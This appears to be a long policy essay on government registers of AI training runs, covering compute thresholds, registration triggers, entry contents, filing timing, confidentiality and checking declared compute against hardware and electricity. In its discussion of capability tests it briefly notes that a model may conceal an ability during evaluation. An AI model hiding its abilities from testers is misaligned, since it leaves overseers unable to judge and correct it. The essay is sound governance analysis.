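An organisation's declarations can all be true and still leave out what matters most. Nuclear inspectors therefore distinguish correctness, meaning that what a country has declared is true, from completeness, meaning that it has declared everything it should. Iraq before 1991 is the standard example of the difference.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check the declarations partly by accounting. For each facility and period, they calculate

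unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a facility starts with 50 kg of enriched uranium, receives 10 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should have 45 kg left, so if inspectors measure only 40 kg, 5 kg is missing. Inspectors also count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits.

Measurement error limits this method at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the error is 1%, 80 kg could go missing without inspectors noticing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so the cameras and seals matter as well as the arithmetic.

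Iraq's declared nuclear material was small in quantity and easy to count, mainly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited regularly, and in November 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they again found the declared fuel in place. Iraq was meanwhile running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly with electromagnetic separators of a type the United States had used in the 1940s. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

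The accounts for the declared material balanced, but inspectors couldn't use them to detect undeclared material. The IAEA could formally request a special inspection at an undeclared place, but it would have needed a reason to suspect one. The agency discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections, which drew on intelligence and on information from a defector.

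Sometimes a check for correctness also exposes an omission. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in one operation. The IAEA analysed samples from the plant and concluded that there had been several operations. It then asked for access to two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had found strong evidence of a false declaration, but they could not force North Korea to open the sites.

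The IAEA's main response to both cases was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it have to declare not only nuclear material but also things such as uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of certain equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that may reveal undeclared enrichment. The IAEA compares the declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade records and other information that the country did not supply.

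The Additional Protocol makes a nuclear programme much harder to hide, because a country would have to conceal the mines, factories and imports that support it as well as the material. But the protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, while North Korea never has, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is also difficult to measure. Very few countries try to build them, and those that want to are less likely to accept extra inspections, so simply comparing countries with and without the protocol would make it look more effective than it is.

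An authority that checked every entry in a register of training runs could confirm that a declared run used the stated number of chips and still miss an undeclared run in the next building. The IAEA had the same problem with nuclear sites before 1991. To find the undeclared run, the authority would need information from outside the register, such as records of chip sales or electricity use.

### How much of the benefit belongs to the list?

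The American and Gujarati trials do not measure what a list contributes, because the authorities could already find the sites in both groups. Measuring that would require comparing inspectors who have a list with inspectors who don't. A list's contribution depends largely on how many sites inspectors would miss without it.

Suppose that an inspection reduces the risk from a training run by 5%, about the size of the effect in the federal workplace study, and that an authority inspects every run it knows about. Suppose also that all runs are equally risky. If the authority would know about 90% of runs without a register, inspections would reduce the total risk by 4.5% without one and by 5% with a complete one, so the register would add half a percentage point. If the authority would know about only 10% of runs without a register, a complete one would add 4.5 points, even though the inspections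 are equally effective.

Britain's crane register was close to the first case. A register of large AI developers would be even closer, because an authority could compile most of the list from the news. If companies complied, a register of training runs could be nearer the second case, especially for models that companies use only in-house.

Two other benefits don't depend on discovery. An entry can help inspectors decide which known runs to visit, as the second Gujarat trial suggests. It also commits the developer to a statement that inspectors can test. If a developer declares a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and inspectors find evidence of 10^26, they have caught a false declaration without having to prove that the run was dangerous. Without an inspection, the authority would have the wrong number on file.

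## Which training runs should have to be registered?

Students train small language models as coursework, so a register of every training run would consist mostly of harmless ones. The law therefore needs a trigger, a test of which runs developers have to register. Most existing laws use training compute, sometimes along with a company's revenue. If the register is supposed to give early warning, developers must be able to apply the trigger before a run starts, which rules out some of the measures that track danger most closely.

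### Why compute is the usual choice

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compared eleven measures that a law could use and concluded that training compute is the best first filter. Compute is easy to estimate in advance and to check from outside. It is also difficult to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model. A test score would be easier to game, because a developer could make the model do badly on that particular test.

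A compute threshold also spares small developers, at least at first. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments. But the compute a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. If that has continued, the larger run would now cost about $35 million, and more companies could afford it.

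Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) list much the same advantages in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They also want the threshold to trigger further scrutiny rather than determine what a developer must do. The agreement between the two papers carries less weight because Lennart Heim co-wrote both, as well as Erben and colleagues' study.

All of them accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text), loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities partly predict risk. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, so compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51^2).

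A crude filter is easier to defend when it triggers only minor obligations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a law only requires registration, a company included by mistake just has some extra paperwork. Rules that stopped developers from deploying a model would need much more careful analysis. This is a good argument that registration imposes little burden, but it assumes that registration would greatly improve the government's knowledge of the most advanced models. Britain's crane register was also cheap, and HSE found no benefit from it.

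### What compute fails to predict

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". One of her examples is the model Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters.

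The models differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP (15 trillion tokens) and Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (3.5 trillion tokens). Llama 3 8B, the better model, still used only about a fifth of the compute.

Hooker also found that the best average score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data and post-training probably account for much of the gain, though some developers may have tuned their models to the leaderboard's questions.

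A threshold can also be wrong for a whole kind of model. The US executive order covered biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used about six times that many, yet Hooker sees no clear sign that it is riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a biological threshold makes sense, since researchers haven't established how well compute predicts what these specialised tools can do. The tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more groups can build them. General models that cover many languages need extra compute, so a threshold could burden their developers for a feature that has little to do with danger.

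Hooker's examples show that a large run can produce a mediocre model. But a register is mainly supposed to give warning of the most capable models, and neither Llama 3 8B nor Falcon was among those in its day. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

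GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI was getting more out of post-training than out of a bigger main run. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because post-training would soon require a lot of compute too.

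OpenAI doesn't publish its compute figures, but by outside estimate GPT-5 very probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a fixed threshold at that level would have covered it. A rule that covered only the very largest runs might have included GPT-4.5 and left out GPT-5.

### How a fixed threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the yearly gain is g, then

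compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). If California's threshold were still 10^26, a developer could then train a model as capable as those just above the threshold today without being covered by the law.

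Estimates of how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, among models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the efficiency gain had reached about fourfold a year.

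| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time until a 10^26 capability needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |

Even this range may be too narrow. Erben and colleagues point out that experiments to measure efficiency in the largest models would be too expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the past gain to changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, smaller runs may be catching up more slowly than the average suggests.

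Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold is static and the AI Act has no automatic formula for changing it. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models. According to Epoch AI, developers trained two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and released over 40 such models in 2023.

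A threshold meant to track the largest training runs should rise as those runs grow, while one meant to track a fixed level of capability should fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose both start at 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years the first threshold should be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the second 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of a factor of 144. Legislators therefore have to decide whether they want to track the largest runs or a fixed level of capability.

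Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year as models advance. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models. Heim and Koessler add that a capability can become less dangerous as society adapts. For example, software companies might use the same AI to fix security flaws before attackers find them.

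Registering only training runs near the frontier makes sense for early warning, as long as somebody acts on the warning. Suppose a model that could help design a pathogen costs $70 million to train today. If training became ten times more efficient and chips halved in price, a much poorer group could train an equally capable model for about $3.5 million, and the register wouldn't include that run because the frontier would have moved on.

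### Capability that takes little training compute

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, because post-training usually added about 1% and rarely more than 14%. But a year later, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and they recommended including it. In July 2025, xAI indicated that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had taken about as much compute as the main run. If each stage of such a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, but a trigger of 10^25 that ignored post-training would miss it.

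Counting all the compute used to train a model still wouldn't have put DeepSeek's R1 on a register that used the EU's threshold. R1 was released in January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on many tests of mathematics and programming. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training brought the total to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. Nobody has linked R1 to a catastrophe, so it isn't clear that it needed to be registered, but if o1 had been dangerous, R1 probably would have been too.

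Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, takes even less compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to retrain several smaller models from other companies. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10 parameters) × (4 × 10^9 tokens), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The 32-billion-parameter model had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the total would also have stayed below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^20 FLOP wouldn't solve this problem, because it would also cover a huge number of ordinary projects.

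Computation during use can also make up for less training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. There are limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. A registration trigger that counted this computation would depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer can't know before training. The paper suggests adding a second, lower training threshold for some systems as a possible fix.

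Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also objects that thresholds reward developers for using less compute, and so speed up the efficiency improvements that make the thresholds obsolete. If developers only have to register, this extra incentive must be tiny. A developer that cuts a $70 million run by a tenth already saves $7 million, and avoiding a short form adds almost nothing. If registration also brought audits, security rules and large fines, a developer just above the threshold would have a much stronger reason to get below it. A threshold that works well for a simple notice could therefore work badly with heavier duties attached.

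### How many models would each threshold cover?

Epoch AI had found more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It checked the large developers one by one, then searched public leaderboards for models from lesser-known companies that scored as well as models known to be above that threshold. This method can't find unreleased models, so the true number was probably higher.

A 2025 statistical forecast estimated that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and that 81 would exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). On those estimates, raising the EU's threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would only roughly halve the number of models covered by then. Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 to grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, and thinks the threshold could become difficult to use after a few years.

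The same 2025 forecast also covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. Their number stays steady at about 14 to 16, with a range of 6 to 35. A small office could handle that many, which is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want to cover.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also suggests moving thresholds, though Cohere, as a developer, has a stake in these laws. Erben and colleagues see several problems with tying the threshold to the largest run. Developers couldn't be sure months ahead whether their run would count, and the leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that hid its largest run would keep the threshold low and force more of its rivals to register. The authority could reduce both problems by publishing each year's threshold in advance, based on expected growth,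 and correcting it at the next review. But the threshold could still miss models that reach similar capabilities with less compute, which Erben and colleagues consider the most serious problem.

All these counts are of models, mostly released ones. A register of runs would also include large experiments and abandoned runs, so the authority should expect more entries than the forecasts suggest.

### Capability tests and company size

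A capability test measures something much closer to danger, such as whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. But there is no model to test before training, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's abilities highly unreliable. The tests are also expensive, and a poor result doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The testers may have prompted it badly, or the developer or the model may have concealed the ability. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safety measures the developer must take.

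Companies sometimes use a measure called effective compute, which is the compute that older methods would have needed to produce a model of the same ability. If methods have become ten times more efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. Setting a threshold in effective compute could keep it from becoming outdated as methods improve, but people disagree about how to measure ability, and developers can only measure it properly after training. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

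The number of users is no help before training either. It helps estimate how many people a faulty model could harm, but not how much harm could come from a model that a company keeps for itself or that a thief steals.

A test of company size is much easier to apply in advance, because it needs only last year's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want laws to cover large developers instead of particular models, favour a test based on spending on AI research and development. It would cover companies with plenty of investors' money but no sales, which the American states' revenue test leaves out. It would also apply whether a company gets its results from a bigger run, better post-training or more computation during use.

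Requiring registration based on company size, though, would miss small companies with efficient methods. DeepSeek's revenue in early 2025 was almost certainly well below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Whether a spending test would have covered it depends on where lawmakers set the limit and whether they counted spending by the hedge fund that owned it.

| Trigger | Can developers apply it before training? | What it misses | Cost to small developers |
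|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Efficient and distilled models; heavy computation during use | Low at first, but rises as compute gets cheaper |
| Compute threshold that follows the largest runs | Yes, if the authority publishes it in advance | Dangerous capabilities that have become cheap | Low |
| Effective compute | Only as a forecast | Abilities outside the chosen measure | High, because they must measure efficiency |
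| Capability tests | No | Abilities that testers fail to find; dangers during training | High if everyone must test |
| Number of users | No | In-house and stolen models | Low |
| Company revenue | Yes | Rich companies without sales; small, efficient ones | None |
| Company spending on AI | Yes | Small, efficient companies | None, apart from keeping accounts |

Combining triggers covers more dangerous runs only if meeting either one is enough to require registration. Suppose a compute test and a company test each cover 80% of dangerous runs, and their misses are unrelated. A law that applies when either test is met covers 96% of those runs (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), while a law that requires both covers 64%. New York and Illinois require both, which keeps the burden down but leaves out every run that fails either test. In practice the misses are related, because a small company with efficient methods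 can fail both tests, so an either-or law would cover less than 96%.

A sensible rule would require companies with very high AI spending to register every run above a low limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, and everyone else to register only runs above a higher limit. The authority would then see the large companies' in-house models and big post-training runs, while universities and start-ups would rarely have to file. If 15 companies each had 20 such runs a year, the authority would receive 300 entries a year from them, which is a lot for a small office but far fewer than if the 10^24 limit applied to everyone.

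A company like DeepSeek could still stay off this register until it released a model. Capability tests would then come too late for the original run, but if an authority found that the model was surprisingly strong, it could require the developer to register later runs of any size.

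## What should an entry contain?

McKernon and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for what an entry should contain. Their 2024 plan for a register of models covers eleven kinds of information, while the EU notice mainly requires two, the compute and how the developer estimated it. The AI Act narrows this gap by also requiring developers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, including a model's architecture and number of parameters.

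### What an authority could do with each field

McKernon and colleagues want a register to collect only information that serves its purpose. A stricter test is whether reading a field could change an official's decision. The table applies this test and shows whether the authority could get the same information from a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that many developers publish at release.

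| Field | McKernon and colleagues' proposal | EU notice | Decision it could inform | Usually in a system card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal entity and emergency contact | Name | Whom to call or take to court | Name only |
| Openness | Licence; access to parameters, data and code | No | Whether to test before a release that nobody can reverse | Yes |
| Size | Total and active parameters, within 10% | Only if used to estimate compute | Whether the compute figure is plausible | Rarely, unless the model is open |
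| Compute | Total including post-training, within 10% | Yes, within 30% | Whether legal duties apply; which models to examine first | Rarely, unless the model is open |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5%; types of data | Only if used to estimate compute | Whether to involve specialists, for example if there is genetic data | Types, but rarely the amount |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers | Only if used to estimate compute | How to interpret size and compute | Rarely in detail |
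| Hardware | Speed of the clusters; any cloud provider | Only if used to estimate compute | Whom to ask for usage records | Sometimes the provider |
| Security | Protection of parameters, data and code | No | Whether to inspect security | In general terms |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the developer's own tests | Only to contest the classification | Whether to ask questions or repeat tests | Yes, selected results |
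| Functions | Main purpose and other known uses | No | Which other regulators to inform | Yes |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and how it responds | No | Whether to expect timely incident reports | Partly |

Compared with system cards, a register would add the most information about a model's size, compute, data and hardware. But these fields mainly help officials choose which models to examine. Test results and security measures are better evidence of danger. McKernon and colleagues would let developers report whichever tests they had run, because they think it is too early to require particular ones. An official who had read a good system card might learn little more from the test results in the register.

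Their list includes a model's release date but not its training dates. A register of training runs would need the expected start and end dates. It should also include the planned tests and the results that would delay release, much as a clinical trial register lists the primary outcome.

Hardware is the most contentious field. Erben and colleagues want the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips are expected to reach, so that the authority can recalculate the compute. McKernon and colleagues fear that hardware details would help saboteurs and hackers, so they would leave out locations and ask mainly for each cluster's total speed. The authority could still calculate the compute if the entry also gave the dates of the run and the share of peak speed, because total speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each.

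### Where one run ends and the next begins

Developers shouldn't have to make a new entry every time a training run restarts, because large runs stop and restart often. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model. After a crash, they could load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) and carry on.

Training compute is harder to report when one base model leads to several others. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 as a family of eight models, and by 2024 there were more than fifty, according to McKernon and colleagues. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and then makes three specialised versions, each with another 2 × 10^24. The whole project took 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but each version took 2.2 × 10^25, counting the base model. An entry should say which of these totals it gives.

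Repeated reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem, because a developer can keep changing a model for years under the same name. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into families and file a full entry only for the most capable version. They suggest requiring a new submission when a version exceeds the previous best by 20% in size, compute or training data. If a developer increased a model's compute tenfold in small steps, this rule would require about twelve new submissions, while the EU's would require none after the first notice.

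A 20% rule could still miss important changes. The post-training that produced DeepSeek's R1 increased total compute by only about a fifth, so it would have been a borderline case. McKernon and colleagues therefore also suggest a new submission when a model does much better on a test of dangerous capabilities, though they admit that no reliable test exists yet.

A better unit might be the compute budget, meaning how many chips a developer commits to a project and for how long. One entry could cover everything done under that budget, including restarts. If the developer later approved another large round of reinforcement learning, it would open a new entry linked to the first. Companies could split their budgets to avoid this, so the law would have to require related projects to be counted together.

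### Counting the compute

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes every calculation that directly updates the parameters. If a developer combines the parameters of several models, it must count the training compute for each. Developers must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

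Developers can leave out:

- evaluations and safety tests
- failed experiments and research that only taught their staff something
- the training of the larger "parent" model in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers during reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

The last exception can determine whether a developer has to notify the Commission. Suppose a developer's main run takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and it used an older model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens of training data. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, generating the data took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify. If it published the data, it would only have to count the 7 × 10^24 FLOP from the main run and would not have to notify, even though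 the model would be the same.

Erben and colleagues would instead count computation that updates the parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state, but not computation that generates a dataset other models could reuse. They would therefore include the practice a model does in reinforcement learning. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it only about 10^11, so a count that ignored the practice games would miss 99.8% of the compute.

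The European Commission lets developers estimate the total from either the hardware or the model's architecture, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly have used anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure that the Commission asks for adds very little information. A developer that honestly estimates 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, wouldn't have to notify the Commission even if the true figure was almost 1.3 × 10^25.

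McKernon and colleagues' 10% margin looks too strict. Erben and colleagues examined 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One reason is that the hardware method tends to count everything the chips do, including work they repeat after a crash. Developers have better data about their own runs than outsiders do, but before training starts even they have to guess how efficiently the chips will run.

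Erben and colleagues would make developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean. If the two were 6 × 10^25 and 8.4 × 10^25, the official figure would be √(6 × 8.4) × 10^25, or about 7.1 × 10^25. Asking for both is a good idea even if the law uses only one, because officials can then ask the developer to explain a large gap between them.

### When to file

An authority has the most time to prepare if the developer files before the run. It can reserve expert staff, set up its own tests, and ask about security before there are trained parameters to steal. Erben and colleagues point out that if an evaluation takes four weeks to set up, the notice must arrive at least four weeks before the model is finished. Before the run, though, officials can only judge the developer's plans.

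Updates at checkpoints would let regulators follow the model's progress. If it did unexpectedly well on a test of hacking skills halfway through, they could ask for better security before training continued. A poor result would be less informative, because post-training might bring out abilities that the testers had missed.

When training ends, the developer knows the final compute and has a model to test. Officials could compare the results with the plan and, if they had access to the model, run their own tests. They would have the most influence if the developer had to wait for them before using the model, but that would be a form of licensing.

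The next important moment is when a company first uses the model internally. Its engineers may use the model for months before release, and the model may have access to the company's code and computers. Updating the entry at this point would let the authority ask what the model can access and who is monitoring it.

McKernon and colleagues prefer registration just before public release, partly so that developers don't have to register models they abandon. They accept that a model could do harm earlier, for example if somebody stole it or the developer lost control of it during testing. In the long term, they want governments to have more insight into development. They also note that American drug companies must file before clinical trials begin. That comparison favours an earlier date, because a clinical trial exposes a limited group of people under supervision and so is more like internal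 use than public release.

If a developer files an entry when it releases a model, an authority can still confirm to customers that the model is registered and ask the developer to fix problems. But if the developer lets anyone download the parameters, nobody can recall the copies, so an entry filed at release would be too late to prevent misuse.

Erben and colleagues recommend three notices: when the developer has allocated the compute, when training is complete, and when the model is final. A fourth notice, when the developer first uses the model internally, would fill the main gap. All four could be updates to one entry, so that officials could see what had changed.

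### One entry from start to finish

Suppose a company called Example AI plans a model with 500 billion active parameters and a main training run of 20 trillion tokens. The run should take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and expects to reach 40% of that speed, so the run should last about 87 days. It files its entry on 8 January 2027, 24 days before the run starts on 1 February.

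The entry also includes a safety commitment. Example AI will give the model 40 hacking tasks, and if it solves 20 or more, the company will delay release and tell the authority.

| Field | First entry, 8 January | Final entry, 1 September | Known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 500 billion | Yes |
| Peak speed of cluster | 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second | 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second | Yes |
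| Compute for private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, generated in 2026 |
| Hacking test and limit | 40 tasks; delay release at 20 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Tokens in main run | 20 trillion | 21 trillion | Estimate |
| Share of peak speed, main run | 40% | 35% | Estimate |
| End of main run | 29 April | 16 May | Estimate |
| Compute for main run | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Estimate |
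| Compute for post-training | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Rough estimate |
| Total compute | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Estimate |
| Test result after post-training | Blank | 23 of 40 on 8 July | No |
| First internal use | Blank | 12 July | No |
| Action after the test | Blank | Release delayed; safeguards added | No |
| Release | Blank | 1 September | No |

The company updates the entry halfway through the main run, on 23 March. The chips are running more slowly than planned, and the model solves 9 of the 40 tasks. When the main run ends on 16 May, the model solves 16, still below the limit. The company then finds that reinforcement learning is working unusually well and continues it until 2 July, using two and a half times the planned compute. On 8 July the finished model solves 23 tasks.

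Example AI tells the authority and postpones the release. A few engineers start using the model on 12 July, on computers without internet access, to develop safeguards. By late August, testers trying to get past the safeguards can make the model complete only 4 of the tasks. The company releases the model on 1 September and closes the entry. Any further large round of training will need a new, linked entry.

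Total compute ended up 18% above the plan. That is within the European Commission's 30% margin and below the 20% increase that McKernon and colleagues suggest should trigger a new submission, so an official who saw only the totals might think nothing important had changed. The warning sign was the growth in post-training, which an entry would show only if it listed post-training separately from the main run.

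Companies should update their entries after events such as a test result above the limit, as well as on a regular schedule. If the company registered the model just before release, officials might first hear of it in late August, after the company had decided how to respond to the test. Quarterly reports like those in the American proposal of 2024 would have revealed the plan early, but the report covering July to September would have arrived after the release.

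### Secrets, theft and staff time

A rival could learn a lot from Example AI's entry, especially how the company divided its compute between the main run and post-training. To protect such secrets, McKernon and colleagues ask for a description of the architecture that would let an expert distinguish the model from similar ones but not copy it. They also ask for the types of training data but not the sources.

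Governments don't always keep secrets well. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment. A register of training runs would be much smaller, but would put information about all the leading developers in one place. A thief couldn't use the register to run their models, because the developers would keep the parameters.

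Test results are a greater danger. McKernon and colleagues recognise that criminals could use detailed results to learn what a model can do and how to get past its safeguards, yet they want developers to provide results for each test question where possible. It would be safer to put only the scores in the register and let inspectors read the full results at the developer's office.

The paperwork would cost a large developer very little. If the first entry takes 100 hours of staff time and each of four updates takes 20, the total is 180 hours, or $27,000 at $150 an hour. Renting chips for Example AI's run would cost about $55 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, so the filing would add about 0.05%. The same cost would be a much heavier burden for a university or start-up.

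The authority would need more staff than a simple list would seem to require. If it received 300 entries a year, each with four updates, it would have 1,500 filings to read. At four hours each, that is 6,000 hours, or nearly four full-time officials, not counting investigations. McKernon and colleagues think routine quarterly updates would burden developers without giving the authority much more safety information, and propose two a year. An authority could save more time by having software accept routine updates and alert officials only when a test result crosses a limit or a deadline passes.

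### Confidential and public fields

McKernon and colleagues would keep everything confidential at first except whether a model is registered, which anyone could check on a website. For a register of runs, the authority could also publish whether the developer's updates are overdue. This would put some pressure on late developers without revealing anything about the model.

When the developer releases the model, the authority could publish the planned tests, the limits and the scores. In the worked example, outsiders would then learn that the model had crossed the limit and that the company had kept its promise to delay. The authority should keep the cluster's speed, the security measures and the training details confidential for longer.

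Whether to publish total compute is harder to decide. Under the EU's test, a company that retrains another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original, so it needs to know the original figure. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU guidelines include fallback thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate that figure. If the authority published the total when the model was released, these companies could use the real figure. Rivals would learn something from it, but much less than from the split between the main run and post-training.

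McKernon and colleagues also propose a logo that developers of registered models could display publicly. This would help customers who are legally required to check whether a model is registered, but many people would probably take it as a sign of approval. An entry number that links to the public fields would help those customers just as well, and anyone who followed the link could see which tests the developer had done.

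## Can an authority tell whether entries are true and none is missing?

Example AI's entry would help an authority only if it passed the nuclear inspectors' tests of correctness and completeness. Erben and colleagues divide methods for checking training compute in much the same way, into those that check a declared amount, those that look for undeclared runs, and those that do some of both. In April 2026, Ansari noted that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

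### Checking a declared amount

An official can start with the hardware calculation described earlier. Suppose a developer says that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that the chips reached 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the run should have taken

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

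If the developer had declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that would mean the chips ran at about 12% of their peak speed, which is well below the usual range, so the official should ask why. A declaration of 10^26 FLOP would have to be false, because the chips couldn't have done that much work even at full speed.

The official can then compare this figure with an estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so smaller gaps are hard to interpret. For example, one method might give 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.8 × 10^25, and only the second figure is above the EU's threshold.

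Electricity use provides a third estimate. The AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 90 days, a site of that size would use about 22 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity company billed the developer for twice that much, the developer might have used more chips than it declared, or the site might also have been doing other work.

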